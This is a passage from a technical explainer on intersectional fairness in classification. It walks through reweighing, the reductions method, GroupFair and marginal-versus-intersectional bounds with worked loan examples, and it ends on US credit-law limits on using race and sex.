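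Recent methods differ mainly in what receives a weight. *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) learns one weight for each group, on datasets with up to 36 groups. *IFFair* (2025) weights individual examples by their estimated influence on unfairness, and limits how much accuracy the model may lose. *FairReweighing* (2025) handles numerical attributes, such as the percentage of a town's residents who are Black, by estimating how common each combination of values is. In a test on predicting crime rates, it reduced the measured unfairness for the Black and white percentages from 0.20 and 0.27 to 0.02 each, but the share of variation the model explained fell from 64% to 49%. Those scores measure unfairness for one attribute at a time, so they do not show whether the method prevents gerrymandering.

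All methods that respond to gaps must measure them, which is difficult in small groups. In the FairGrad example, a batch of 64 people contains on average about three Black women who would repay. Maheshwari and Perrot found that FairGrad worked with batches as small as 8 on a large set of photographs, but they compared only men and women in that test. They warn that a model trained on few examples per group may be fair on the training data but unfair on new data, a problem called fairness overfitting.

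### Learning about a small group from related groups

Weights can make a few examples count for more, but they can't add information. Wang and colleagues therefore asked whether a model could learn about Black women from groups that share one attribute with them. They trained small neural networks on one group at a time, using the same number of examples for each, and tested them on Black women. They measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

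| Prediction task | Trained on Black women | White women | Black men | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 75% | 77% | 75% | 76% |
| Public health insurance | 74% | 71% | 73% | 72% |
| Travel time to work | 67% | 63% | 64% | 59% |

For income, the choice of training group made little difference, so a shortage of Black women in the data need not make the ranking worse. For the other two tasks, training on Black women gave the best result, although the margins of error were one or two points and the advantage on health insurance was slight.

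Wang and colleagues then looked for the mixture of examples from white women and Black men that worked best for Black women, and gradually replaced some of those examples with ones from Black women. On health insurance, the replacements hardly improved the AUC, so the data on the two related groups already contained most of the useful information. On travel time, the replacements helped, though the results were noisy. The data on both related groups apparently lacked some information about Black women's travel patterns.

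A designer could run the same test before deciding what to do about a small intersection. If related groups are informative, a model that shares information between them may do better than one that puts heavy weights on a handful of people. If not, the lender needs data on more Black women. But AUC measures only how well a model ranks people within the group, so a high AUC doesn't mean the group's acceptance rate is fair.

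Training on finer groups does not always make a model fairer. Wang and colleagues trained models with Asian and Pacific Islander people as one group, as two groups, or as more than ten, such as Hmong and Cambodian. They always measured fairness on the finest groups, but training on those groups did not always give the smallest gaps. This may be because models overfit the smaller groups, or because some groups are similar enough to benefit from being treated as one. They recommend testing several groupings for training while checking fairness on the finest ones available. They also caution that relying too heavily on related groups could defeat the purpose of intersectionality.

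## How does a fairness constraint become a series of ordinary weighted training problems?

Reweighing sets the weights once, before training. The reductions method of Agarwal and colleagues retrains the classifier with new weights until its decisions satisfy the fairness constraint. FairGrad also updates its weights, but it works only for models that use gradient-based training. The reductions method also works with other models, such as decision trees, and provides guarantees about the accuracy and fairness of the result.

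### Fairness as a set of averages

The method requires the fairness constraint to take the form of inequalities between averages. If we count an acceptance as 1 and a refusal as 0, a group's acceptance rate is the average of its decisions. Write μ(a) for the average in group a, μ for the average over everyone, and c for the largest gap the designer will tolerate. Demographic parity then gives two inequalities for each group:

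μ(a) − μ ≤ c

μ − μ(a) ≤ c

The first inequality fails if the lender accepts too many people from the group, and the second fails if it accepts too few. In the loan table, μ is 0.50 and the average for Black women is 0.30. With a tolerance of 0.01, the first inequality holds for Black women but the second fails, because their average is 0.20 below μ. The four intersections give eight inequalities. Equalised odds needs sixteen, because it compares the averages separately for people with positive and negative labels.

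Other criteria fit the same form as long as the classifier doesn't affect who counts towards each average, as when people are selected by their group and true label. Calibration doesn't fit because, for a yes-or-no classifier, it requires, among other things, that the people the classifier accepts repay at the same rate in every group, and a different classifier accepts different people.

This matters because the method mixes classifiers. Suppose one classifier accepts 10 Black women, of whom 9 repay (90%), and another accepts 90, of whom 45 repay (50%). If the lender tosses a fair coin for each applicant to choose the classifier, the repayment rate among those accepted is 54%, not the midpoint of 70%, because most of the accepted women come from the second classifier. The mixture's acceptance and error rates, however, are simple averages of the two classifiers' rates, and the mathematics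 below relies on this.

### Putting a price on each gap

The designer wants the classifier with the fewest errors among those that satisfy every inequality. Ordinary training programs can't handle such a restriction, so Agarwal and colleagues move it into the objective. They multiply each violation by a dual weight λ(k) of zero or more and add the results to the error. Mathematicians call the total a Lagrangian:

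L = training error + sum over constraints k of λ(k) × (gap(k) − tolerance(k))

We can treat L as the payoff in a game between a learner and an auditor. The learner chooses a classifier to minimise L, and the auditor chooses dual weights to maximise it, with a limit B on the sum of the weights. The auditor increases L by putting more weight on violated constraints. At equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing their choice, and the learner's choice is the most accurate fair classifier, apart from a small error that depends on B.

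The algorithm, called exponentiated gradient, approaches the equilibrium in rounds. It keeps a running score θ(k) for each constraint, which starts at zero.

1. It turns the scores into dual weights with the formula λ(k) = B × exp(θ(k)) / (1 + the sum of exp(θ) over all constraints).
2. It uses the dual weights to calculate each example's cost for acceptance and for refusal, and converts the costs into labels and weights.
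3. It trains a new classifier on the weighted examples.
4. It measures the new classifier's gaps, subtracts the tolerances, multiplies the results by a small step size and adds them to the scores.
5. It averages all the classifiers and all the dual weights so far. If neither player could gain more than a small amount ν against the other's average, it stops. Otherwise it starts another round.

The exponential function gives a repeatedly violated constraint a growing share of the total penalty. In the first round all the dual weights are equal, so the penalties for "too many" and "too few" cancel out and the program trains an ordinary classifier.

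For demographic parity, only the difference between a group's two dual weights matters. Let λ(a) be the weight on "too many" minus the weight on "too few", so that it is negative for a group with too few acceptances, and let p(a) be the group's share of the training data. The costs for a person in group A with label Y are

C0 = 1 if Y is 1, otherwise 0

C1 = (1 if Y is 0, otherwise 0) + λ(A)/p(A) − the sum of λ(a) over all groups

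Dividing by p(A) accounts for how much one decision changes a group's acceptance rate. Among 1,000 applicants, accepting one more person from a group of 100 raises that group's rate by one percentage point but changes the overall error by only a tenth of a point. The last term is needed because the same acceptance also raises the overall rate, with which every group is compared.

### One round with the loan applicants

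Suppose the labels are the past decisions in the loan table and the first classifier reproduces the table's rates. Suppose also that the lender imposes a single constraint, that Black women have the same acceptance rate as applicants overall. Let B be 3, the step size 0.125 and the tolerance zero. The gap of 0.20, multiplied by the step size, moves the scores to +0.025 for "too few" and −0.025 for "too many". The formula turns these scores into dual weights of 1.025 and 0.975, so λ for Black women is −0.05.

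Black women make up 10% of applicants, so the cost of accepting one changes by −0.05/0.1 + 0.05 = −0.45. The cost of accepting anyone else rises by 0.05. The last two rows of the table repeat the calculation with the same dual weight on a group that makes up 1% of applicants.

| Applicant | Past decision | C0 | C1 | Training label | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black woman | Accepted | 1 | −0.45 | accept | 1.45 |
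| Black woman | Refused | 0 | 0.55 | refuse | 0.55 |
| Anyone else | Accepted | 1 | 0.05 | accept | 0.95 |
| Anyone else | Refused | 0 | 1.05 | refuse | 1.05 |
| Member of a 1% group | Accepted | 1 | −4.95 | accept | 5.95 |
| Member of a 1% group | Refused | 0 | −3.95 | accept | 3.95 |

A classifier that can estimate each person's chance of past acceptance will now accept Black women whose chance is above 27.5%, and other applicants whose chance is above 52.5%. Reweighing also lowered the threshold for Black women, to 30%, but it made only one adjustment. Here the lender measures the new acceptance rate and adjusts the dual weight again. If the lender constrained all four groups, Black men would also get a positive dual weight, which would raise their threshold.

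The dual weight fixes the total bonus for a group, which is 45 for the 100 Black women and 49.5 for the ten people in the 1% group. That is 0.45 per person in the larger group and 4.95 in the smaller one. In the 1% group, this bonus turns the people the staff refused into examples of people to accept, with almost four times the normal weight. All ten members now have the same label, so the program learns nothing from the difference between those the staff accepted and those they refused.

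This makes training unstable. Labels in the 1% group flip once the dual weight passes about −0.01, compared with −0.11 for Black women. A step that slightly corrects the larger group can therefore take the smaller one from too few acceptances to accepting everyone, and the next round then corrects in the opposite direction. If the classifier can't use group membership directly, ten heavily weighted examples may also change the decisions for other people who resemble them.

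Criteria that use the true label make the problem worse because they split people into smaller groups. Under equalised odds, the divisor is the share of people who belong to a given group and have a given label, which is only 0.03 for Black women whom the staff accepted. The same dual weight of −0.05 then lowers the cost of accepting them by about 1.57 instead of 0.45.

### More groups need more data, not many more rounds

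For demographic parity with |A| groups, Agarwal and colleagues prove that the algorithm stops after at most

16 B² log(2|A| + 1) / ν²

rounds. With four groups the logarithm is 2.2, and with the 1,024 intersections of ten two-valued attributes it is 7.6. If B and ν stay the same, multiplying the number of groups by 256 therefore multiplies the limit on rounds by only about 3.5.

The limit on the number of rounds is far too high to predict actual running times. On the training data, the final mixture can exceed its tolerance by up to (1 + 2ν)/B, so B must be about 100 to keep the excess to about one percentage point. With that B, a ν of 0.01 and four groups, the limit is 3.5 billion rounds. Fairlearn, an open-source Python library that grew out of the method, stops after 50 by default. After each round it searches for the best mixture of the classifiers it has already trained, which helps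 it finish early.

Accuracy and fairness on new applicants depend on the number of people in each group. For most families of classifiers, the uncertainty about a group's acceptance rate shrinks with the square root of that number. If a million applicants are split into equal groups, the typical chance variation in a group's rate is about 0.1 percentage points with four groups and 1.6 points with 1,024. Small groups are therefore a much bigger obstacle to fairness across many intersections than computing time.

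In their theory, Agarwal and colleagues give smaller groups a larger tolerance, in proportion to one over the square root of the group's size. A group 100 times smaller may then have a gap about ten times larger, whereas the size-weighted violation would allow a gap 100 times larger. So the reductions method also discounts small groups in theory, but only by as much as the uncertainty justifies. In their experiments, however, they gave every group the same tolerance.

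### Why the answer is a mixture of classifiers

The algorithm returns the average of its classifiers rather than the last one. To make a decision, the lender draws one classifier at random from all the rounds and follows its prediction. This randomised classifier can reach acceptance rates that no single classifier can.

The 100 Black women in the earlier example differ only in credit history. Staff accepted 56% of the 32 with a long history and 18% of the 68 with a short one. A classifier using these features must treat women with the same history alike, so its sensible choices are to accept none of them, the 32 with a long history, or all 100. If it accepts half of all other applicants whatever the penalty for unfairness, then fairness requires it to accept 50% of Black women, which none of these choices achieves. Reweighing left the rate at 32%.

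With the reductions method, the penalty on the gap rises until the dual weight is about −0.07. Accepting the women with a short history then gives a lower loss than refusing them, and the next classifier accepts all 100 women. Their acceptance rate is now too high, so the penalty falls and a later classifier refuses the 68 with a short history again. The classifiers keep alternating, so the last one alone would be unfair in one direction or the other. In the long run about 26% of them accept all the women, which gives an average rate of 32% + 0.26 × 68%, or 50%.

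Randomisation can also improve accuracy. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (2024) gives an example in which only two deterministic classifiers satisfy demographic parity, one that accepts everybody and one that accepts nobody. Both have an error rate of 1/2, while a randomised classifier satisfies the same constraint with an error rate of 3/8.

### Grid search

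Agarwal and colleagues offer a second version for designers who want a single deterministic classifier. Instead of solving the game, the designer trains one classifier for each of a range of fixed dual weights and keeps the one with the best balance of accuracy and fairness. This is easy with two groups and demographic parity, because the penalty adjustments for the two groups must cancel out when weighted by group size. Choosing one adjustment therefore determines the other, so the search has a single dimension.

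Each further group adds dimensions to the search. With the four intersections of race and gender, the search has three dimensions for demographic parity and six for equalised odds. Trying ten values in each dimension takes 1,000 rounds of training for demographic parity and 1,000,000 for equalised odds. With 1,024 groups, the number of rounds would have more than a thousand digits. Agarwal and colleagues judged that even the four-group search needed too much computation to be practical.

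Fairlearn has allowed grid search with more than two groups since version 0.4.6. Its default grid contains only ten combinations of dual weights, or about two values per dimension for four groups. The classifier found with this default is probably not close to the best available.

Grid search has a practical advantage for large models. *FIFA* (2022), which combines the reductions method with a technique for imbalanced data, notes that a randomised classifier requires storing every model from every round, while grid search requires storing only one.

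### What the experiments found

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method in 2018 on four datasets, with a quarter of each held back for testing.

| Dataset | People | Prediction | Protected attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 | High income | Gender |
| COMPAS | 7,918 | Reoffending | Race (Black or white) |
| Law school | 20,649 | Passing the bar exam | Race (Black or white) |
| Dutch census | 60,420 | Prestigious occupation | Gender |

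They repeated the Adult experiment with four groups, defined by gender and whether a person was white. For each dataset they used logistic regression (a simple linear method) and an ensemble of decision trees, and they varied the tolerance from 0.1 to 10 percentage points. They compared the results with reweighing, with massaging (which they call relabelling), and with the post-processing method of Hardt and colleagues, which adjusts a trained classifier's output separately for each group without changing the classifier itself.

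The reductions method matched or beat all three, within statistical uncertainty. Reweighing gave a reasonable trade-off between accuracy and fairness but often left a substantial gap, as the credit-history example would suggest. Relabelling was frequently both less accurate and less fair than some alternative, and it couldn't run on the four-group data because it handles only two groups. Agarwal and colleagues could not distinguish the gaps left by post-processing from zero, but its error rate was sometimes higher. Post-processing also requires the lender to know each applicant's protected attributes when making the decision, whereas the reductions method needs them only for training. Almost every method removed much of the unfairness with little loss of accuracy, and the largest relative increase in errors was on the Dutch census.

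This is encouraging but limited evidence for intersectional fairness. Only one of the five comparisons involved intersecting groups, and it combined all racial minorities into one category. Four groups in a dataset of almost 50,000 people are also a much easier test than dozens of groups with a few members each.

More recent tests show that results depend on the constraint and on the training program. Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco (2026), in *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness*, extended the method to predictions with more than two possible outcomes and to several fairness criteria at once. They also ran the original version with logistic regression on Adult, COMPAS and a German credit dataset. On Adult, enforcing demographic parity made the classifier less fair than an ordinary one by two measures based on the true labels. Enforcing demographic parity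 and equalised odds together reduced unfairness on every measure and dataset, though usually by less than a constraint aimed at that measure did.

In tests with more than two outcomes, Boubekraoui and colleagues found that the extended method did better than a rival that resamples the training data when both used boosted decision trees, but worse when both used random forests. They suggest that random forests turn the changing weights into noise. A designer can treat the training program as a black box, but shouldn't expect every program to work equally well. All these tests used one protected attribute per dataset.

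### Is it fair to draw lots?

Critics often object that randomised classifiers treat identical people differently. In the credit-history example, each Black woman with a short history has a 26% chance of a loan. Two of them can submit the same application on the same day and get different answers. The same can happen to one woman who applies twice, unless the lender keeps a record of the first draw. A lender that must explain its refusals would also have trouble giving a random draw as the reason.

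*Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) collects objections to a cruder kind of randomisation, in which the designer equalises error rates by making random decisions for some members of the group with fewer errors. This discards useful information. The people who get random decisions are chosen by chance rather than because their cases are the hardest to judge. The method also levels down, since the group with more errors gains nothing.

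These objections apply less strongly to the reductions method, because the random draw affects only the people on whom the classifiers disagree. In the example, all the women with a long credit history get a loan, and those with a short history gain a chance they didn't have before. But the algorithm doesn't guarantee that the classifiers will disagree only about borderline cases. If a tiny group makes training unstable, some classifiers in the mixture may misjudge clear cases.

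Defenders can also reply that deterministic classifiers are partly arbitrary. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) treats a trained classifier as one draw from the many that the same program could have produced from different samples of the same population. An applicant near the boundary may be refused because of which past customers happened to be in the training data. But the lender makes that draw once for everybody, so identical applicants get identical answers. That answers a complaint about unequal treatment, though I doubt it would satisfy someone who objects to arbitrariness.

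Randomisation can also be defended as a way to treat similar people similarly. A fixed threshold gives opposite answers to two applicants who fall just either side of it, whereas a probability of acceptance can rise gradually. For this reason, *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) describes randomised classifiers as promising when applicants may alter their features to get a better result. But the probabilities in a mixture from the reductions method can also jump sharply, as they do from 26% to 100% in the credit-history example.

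A lender can also remove the randomness afterwards. For instance, it could compute a fixed number between 0 and 1 from the details of each application and accept a woman with a short history if her number is below 0.26. Identical applications would then always get the same answer, and the group's acceptance rate would stay close to 50% as long as the applications differed enough in their details. But a trivial difference, such as one extra pound of income, could reverse the decision. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) reports that an earlier method of this kind typically gave similar people very different predictions. It looks for deterministic classifiers that preserve the overall rates and still treat similar people similarly.

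The simplest alternative is to choose one classifier from the mixture. Agarwal and colleagues accept that this may reduce accuracy or cause a modest violation of the constraint. The size of the violation depends on the features. With only credit history, the lender would have to accept either 32% or 100% of Black women when the target is 50%. With detailed financial records, classifiers could differ by a few applicants at a time, and one of them would probably come close to the target.

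### Several protected attributes in Fairlearn

A Fairlearn user can supply race and gender as separate columns. The library joins the two values into a single label for each person, such as "Black, woman", and applies the fairness constraint to the resulting groups. According to its release notes, Fairlearn *v0.6.2* (2021) fixed a bug that cut long labels short and could merge different groups.

Joining the columns protects the full intersections and, through them, the single-attribute groups. It doesn't work for a designer who wants to constrain only the larger, overlapping groups, perhaps because the intersections are too small. Fairlearn's *Mitigation*, an older edition of the user guide, specifies that each person has only one value of the sensitive feature, which rules out being in "women" and "Black applicants" at once. This restriction comes from the library's ready-made constraints,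 not from the inequalities of Agarwal and colleagues, which allow a person to count towards any number of averages.

Fairlearn compares each group's rate with the overall rate, so with a tolerance of one percentage point, two groups can still differ by two points. Ratio limits work the same way, so a user who wants every group's rate to be at least 80% of every other's needs a setting stricter than 0.8. At 0.8, one group could be at 80% of the overall rate and another at 125%, which makes the first only 64% of the second. A setting of about 0.9 is enough.

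The user sets one tolerance for all groups, whatever their size. In a group of ten people, a single decision changes the acceptance rate by ten percentage points, so only a mixture of classifiers is likely to get within one point of the target, and meeting the target for those ten is weak evidence that it will be met for the next ten. Fairlearn's *Intersecting Groups*, the current guide to measuring unfairness across several attributes, warns that some intersections may have very few members or none, and strongly recommends reporting the number of people alongside each result.

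Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *BiMi Sheets*, checked the documentation of 20 bias-reduction methods and found no clear statement of which combinations of protected attributes Fairlearn's reductions can handle. They had the same difficulty with AIF360's version of exponentiated gradient, although AIF360 accepts several protected attributes as input.

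## What does the most accurate fair classifier look like when groups overlap?

Fairlearn's ready-made constraints don't support overlapping groups, but Yang and colleagues worked out what the best classifier looks like when a person can belong to several constrained groups at once. They first assumed that the designer has unlimited data and so knows each person's exact probability p of having a positive label. Statisticians call the most accurate rule in that situation the Bayes-optimal classifier. No training method can produce a more accurate one, so it is a useful benchmark.

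Without a fairness constraint, the optimal rule accepts everyone whose p is above 50%. With one, Yang and colleagues prove that an optimal rule has this form:

decision = h1(x) with probability β(a), and h2(x) otherwise

Here a is the person's intersectional group, and h1 and h2 are weighted classifiers. Each minimises the expected cost of mistakes, where the cost of a mistake can differ between groups. With any sensible costs, such a classifier accepts the members of a group whose p is above some threshold. Each intersectional group therefore has two thresholds and its own probability of using the first, even if the lender sets fairness constraints only for men, women, Black applicants and white applicants.

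The result depends on several assumptions:

- The protected attributes alone determine who belongs to each group.
- The value of p varies continuously, so no sizeable set of people share exactly the same p.
- The error and the unfairness are both linear in the groups' rates of correct and incorrect decisions, as they are for demographic parity and equalised odds.
- At least one classifier satisfies the constraint.
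- The classifier can use the protected attributes.

The proof has four steps. First, the rates for women are averages of the rates for white women and Black women, so any constraint on overlapping groups is also a constraint on the intersections. Second, a lender that chooses randomly between two classifiers can achieve any set of rates between theirs, so the achievable rates within one intersection form a convex set, a shape without dents or holes. Third, every point in a convex set lies on a straight line between two points on its edge. Fourth, a weighted classifier can achieve the rates at each point on the edge. So each intersection needs at most two weighted classifiers and a random choice between them.

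The loan table can illustrate the mixing. Suppose the lender accepts a Black woman outright with probability 2/7 and otherwise follows its old rule, which accepts 30%. The acceptance rate for Black women becomes 2/7 + 5/7 × 30% = 50%. The same approach works for the other groups:

| Group | Old rate | Alternative to the old rule | Probability of the alternative | New rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 45% | accept | 1/11 | 50% |
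| White women | 55% | refuse | 1/11 | 50% |
| Black men | 70% | refuse | 2/7 | 50% |
| Black women | 30% | accept | 2/7 | 50% |

This shows the mechanism but is not optimal. On average, the lender randomly accepts 20 of the 70 Black women it used to refuse. It would make fewer mistakes if it instead lowered the threshold for Black women until it accepted the 20 of these with the highest p.

For demographic parity, the lender does not need the random choice if p varies continuously, because a single threshold for each intersection can reach any acceptance rate. *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng, 2022) proposes a method based on group-specific thresholds. Randomness helps when many people share the same p, as in the credit-history example, or when the criterion fixes two rates at once. Under equalised odds, a group's true-positive and false-positive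 rates must both match a target, but moving one threshold changes both. Choosing randomly between two thresholds gives the lender a second adjustment.

### One price for each group a person belongs to

A designer who constrains only single-attribute groups doesn't need a separate dual weight for every intersection. For demographic parity, the cost of accepting a person changes by

sum of λ(g)/P(g) over the groups g the person belongs to − sum of λ(g) over all groups

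This is the adjustment from the reductions method, except that the first sum there had only one term. Suppose a different lender accepts too few women and too few Black applicants, and the dual weight is −0.05 for each group. Half of the applicants are women and a fifth are Black, so the adjustments are −0.10 for being a woman and −0.25 for being Black. The last term adds 0.10 for everyone.

| Group | Change in the cost of accepting | Accept if p is above |
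|---|---|---|
| White men | +0.10 | 55% |
| White women | 0 | 50% |
| Black men | −0.15 | 42.5% |
| Black women | −0.25 | 37.5% |

Two dual weights produce four thresholds, but the thresholds for Black women and white men always have the same sum as those for Black men and white women. In the original loan table, Black women and white men have too few acceptances while the other two groups have too many, and no combination of single-attribute weights can correct that pattern. The algorithm would not adjust for it anyway, because the gaps by race and by gender are already zero. The optimal rule sets a threshold for each intersection, but it is fair to the intersections only if the designer makes that a requirement.

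### The GroupFair algorithm

Real lenders have to estimate p from limited data. Yang and colleagues turned their analysis into an algorithm called GroupFair. Like the reductions method, it alternates between finding the best classifier for the current dual weights and adjusting those weights based on the measured gaps, and it returns a random mixture of all the classifiers it found. Each dual weight stays between 0 and a limit B.

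GroupFair has two ways of finding the classifier in each round. In the plug-in version, the designer estimates p once, and the algorithm only recalculates thresholds like those in the table above each round. This is fast, but the decisions depend on the quality of the estimates. In the retraining version, the algorithm converts the costs into weights and trains a new classifier every round, which takes longer but doesn't require a good estimate of p.

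When the groups don't overlap, GroupFair reduces to earlier methods. The retraining version becomes the reductions method of Agarwal and colleagues if there are two outcomes and the dual weights follow the exponentiated gradient formula. The plug-in version becomes FairCOCO, a 2018 method by Harikrishna Narasimhan, if each dual weight moves in proportion to its gap and is clipped to the range from 0 to B. FairCOCO uses half the data to estimate p and the other half to measure group sizes and gaps.

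### What the experiments found

Yang and colleagues tested GroupFair on four small datasets, with demographic parity as the criterion.

| Dataset | Size | Prediction | Protected attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 neighbourhoods | High violent crime | 12 racial statistics |
| Adult | 2,020 people | High income | 7, covering age, sex and race |
| German credit | 1,000 people | Good credit | Age, sex, foreign worker status |
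| Law school | 1,823 students | Passing the bar exam | Age, gender, family income |

The first experiment applied fairness constraints to groups defined by a single attribute. It compared GroupFair with a linear classifier that penalises the squared difference between each group's average predicted probability and the overall average. Across 20 settings of the tolerance, both versions of GroupFair traded off error and unfairness much better than this baseline. The plug-in version seemed to violate fairness more often on new data, which Yang and colleagues tentatively attribute to errors in the estimates of p.

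The second experiment constrained all partial combinations of the attributes, using the size-weighted violation, and compared GroupFair with the auditing method of Kearns and colleagues. The two methods were about equally accurate and fair, and differed mainly in speed. The table gives average training times in seconds for three of the datasets.

| Method | Groups constrained | Adult | German credit | Law school |
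|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroupFair, retraining | Single-attribute | 212.9 | 16.5 | 13.4 |
| GroupFair, plug-in | Single-attribute | 10.5 | 6.3 | 8.8 |
| Penalty | Single-attribute | 4.5 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| GroupFair, retraining | Partial combinations | 817.0 | 40.4 | 49.4 |
| GroupFair, plug-in | Partial combinations | 699.8 | 13.0 | 17.7 |
| Kearns and colleagues | Partial combinations | 2,213.7 | 821.5 | 1,674.4 |

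GroupFair was between 20 and 95 times as fast as the auditing method on German credit and law school, but only about three times as fast on Adult. Yang and colleagues' description of it as one to two orders of magnitude faster therefore doesn't hold for Adult. The gain was probably smaller there because GroupFair lists every combination in the data before training. Three two-valued attributes have 27 partial combinations, while Adult's seven have up to 2,187.

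Neither experiment tried to equalise acceptance rates across full intersections without weighting the intersections by size. Yang and colleagues thought this was statistically impossible in most cases, because most intersections are empty. The results therefore do not show whether GroupFair can protect small intersections.

### Guarantees that depend on the smallest group

For the retraining version, Yang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap for new applicants exceeds the tolerance by no more than about

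(1 + ν)/B + constant × √( (d log n + log(1/δ)) / n )

Here ν is the distance from equilibrium, d is the VC dimension of the classifiers, and n is the number of people in the smallest constrained group. The experiments set B to 50, so the first term alone allows an excess of two percentage points. The accuracy guarantee uses the size of the whole dataset instead of the smallest group, so a large dataset with a small group can have a strong guarantee for accuracy but a weak one for fairness.

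In the loan data, the smallest single-attribute group is the 200 Black applicants. Ignoring the logarithm, the square root is about 1.4 times as large for an intersection of 100 people as for those 200 applicants, and about 4.5 times as large for a group of 10. Designers therefore have a practical reason to constrain only the larger, overlapping groups.

The plug-in version's guarantee is also weaker for small groups. It multiplies the average error in p by one over each group's share of the population, because all of the error might fall on one group. For a group that makes up 1% of applicants, the multiplier is 100. Yang and colleagues think some dependence on the smallest group's size is unavoidable unless the designer weights violations by group size, and they acknowledge that their method does not solve the problem for severely under-represented minorities.

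### Why fairness to intersections implies marginal fairness

Suppose the acceptance rate of every intersection is within c of the overall rate r. The rate for women must then also be within c of r:

1. White women are 80% of the women in the loan data and Black women are 20%, so r(women) = 0.8 × r(white women) + 0.2 × r(Black women).
2. Subtracting r from both sides gives r(women) − r = 0.8 × (r(white women) − r) + 0.2 × (r(Black women) − r).
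3. Both brackets are between −c and c, so their weighted average is too.

The same argument works for any other combination of intersections, and for equal opportunity if we count only people with positive labels. Yang and colleagues extend it to any measure that is never worse for a combined group than for the worst of its parts. The size-weighted violation lacks this property, as the COMPAS figures for gender showed.

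Exact marginal parity does not imply exact parity across the intersections, as the loan table showed, and the gap between the two conditions widens as the number of attributes grows. With M two-valued attributes, marginal parity imposes only M equations, such as "women and men have the same rate", while parity across the intersections imposes 2^M − 1. With ten attributes, the counts are 10 and 1,023.

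This freedom can make a classifier more accurate. Yang and colleagues give an example with three independent attributes, each held by half the population, where people with more of the attributes are more likely to have a positive label. The calculation assumes that the classifier can identify everyone's true label, so it makes mistakes only where fairness requires them.

| Attributes held | Share of population | Positive labels | Accepted under marginal fairness | Accepted under intersectional fairness |
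|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1/8 | 86.4% | 46.4% | 38.4% |
| Two | 3/8 | 57.6% | 57.6% | 38.4% |
| One | 3/8 | 38.4% | 38.4% | 38.4% |
| None | 1/8 | 25.6% | 65.6% | 38.4% |
| Error rate | | | 10.0% | 14.8% |

Under marginal fairness, the optimal classifier accepts people with all three attributes less often than people with none, although the first group has more than three times as many positive labels. Refusing one person with all three attributes lowers three marginal rates at once, so this satisfies the constraint with the least loss of accuracy. The classifier is the most accurate one that the constraint allows, so the gerrymandering doesn't come from noisy data or poor training.

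### When is checking one attribute at a time nearly enough?

Molina and Loiseau (2022), in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, looked for conditions under which single-attribute figures do reveal how unfair a classifier is to intersections. They measure unfairness by the logarithm of the ratio between groups' rates, as in differential fairness. Their result requires the attributes to be independent of each other both in the whole population and among people who receive the same prediction. The acceptance rate of an intersection is then a simple product:

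P(accept | a) = r × product over attributes k of P(accept | a_k) / r

If the ratios multiply, and women are accepted at 0.9 times the overall rate and Black applicants at 0.8 times, Black women are accepted at 0.72 times the overall rate. Because logarithms turn products into sums, the epsilon for the intersections is then at most the sum of the epsilons for the single attributes. Perfect marginal fairness therefore guarantees perfect intersectional fairness, but small gaps can add up. Ten attributes with an epsilon of 0.1 each could produce an epsilon of 1.0, meaning one group's rate is 2.7 times another's.

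The loan table meets the first condition but not the second. Half of each race are women, so race and gender are independent among applicants. Among accepted applicants, 20% are Black and 50% are women. If race and gender were independent in this group, 10% would be Black women, but the actual figure is 6%. The single-attribute epsilons sum to zero, while the true epsilon is 0.85. Molina and Loiseau give a similar counterexample with an epsilon of ln 3, or 1.10, and say that real data will almost never meet both conditions.

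For other cases, they prove a bound that allows some exceptions. Suppose we draw a prediction at random, draw two people at random from those who receive it, and compare how often their groups receive that prediction. With probability at least 1 − δ, the logarithm of the ratio is no more than

2√2 × s/√δ + sum of the single-attribute epsilons

where s = (σ^(2/3) + σ_y^(2/3))^(3/2)

We calculate σ by dividing each intersection's actual share of the population by the share it would have under independence, taking the logarithm, and finding the standard deviation across people. We calculate σ_y the same way, using shares among people who receive the same prediction. Both are zero when the two conditions hold. Because s is built from averages over everyone, its estimation error depends on the size of the whole dataset, not of each group.

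In the loan table, σ is 0 and σ_y is 0.20, so s is also 0.20. With δ at 0.1, the bound is 1.77, which allows one group's rate to be almost six times another's. The largest ratio in the table is only 2.3, so the bound holds but is too loose to be useful to the lender.

Molina and Loiseau found that their bounds were loose on real data too. They trained a random forest to predict poverty from 1990 American census data with about 2.5 million records. They examined 12 sets of eight protected attributes, such as sex, being Hispanic and not speaking English at home. They chose sets in which every intersection included people who received each prediction, so they could calculate the true epsilon and compare it with estimates from samples of 100 to 2,000 people.

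The sum of single-attribute epsilons did better than the bounds and was reasonably close to the true value on average. As the samples grew, it also stabilised faster than an estimate that adds a constant α to the counts in each intersection. Even with 2,000 people, that smoothed estimate hardly changed when the true epsilon did, because it depended mostly on α. This supports Němeček and colleagues' objection to smoothing when there are many attributes.

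Molina and Loiseau improved the sum by merging some of the attributes. Their procedure starts with the attributes separate. At each step, it considers the pairs for which every combination of values occurs with each prediction in the data, and merges the pair that gives the smallest s, until no pair can be merged. With enough data, it eventually merges all the attributes and gives the true epsilon. In the loan data, it would merge race and gender immediately and find the gap for Black women. Without merging, the sum can miss gerrymandering completely, so a low value is reassuring only if the designer has some evidence that the attributes don't interact.

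### May a lender use race and gender to make decisions?

A lender that sets a different threshold for each intersection has to know the applicant's race and gender when it decides, and American credit law largely forbids lenders from considering either. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, reproduced by OpenJurist, bans discrimination by race or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a creditor "shall not consider race, color, religion, national origin, or sex" unless the law permits or requires it (Code of Federal Regulations, 2017). Lenders also face limits on asking for this information, with exceptions for monitoring and for special purpose credit programmes, according to *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)*, a manual from the FDIC, a federal bank regulator.

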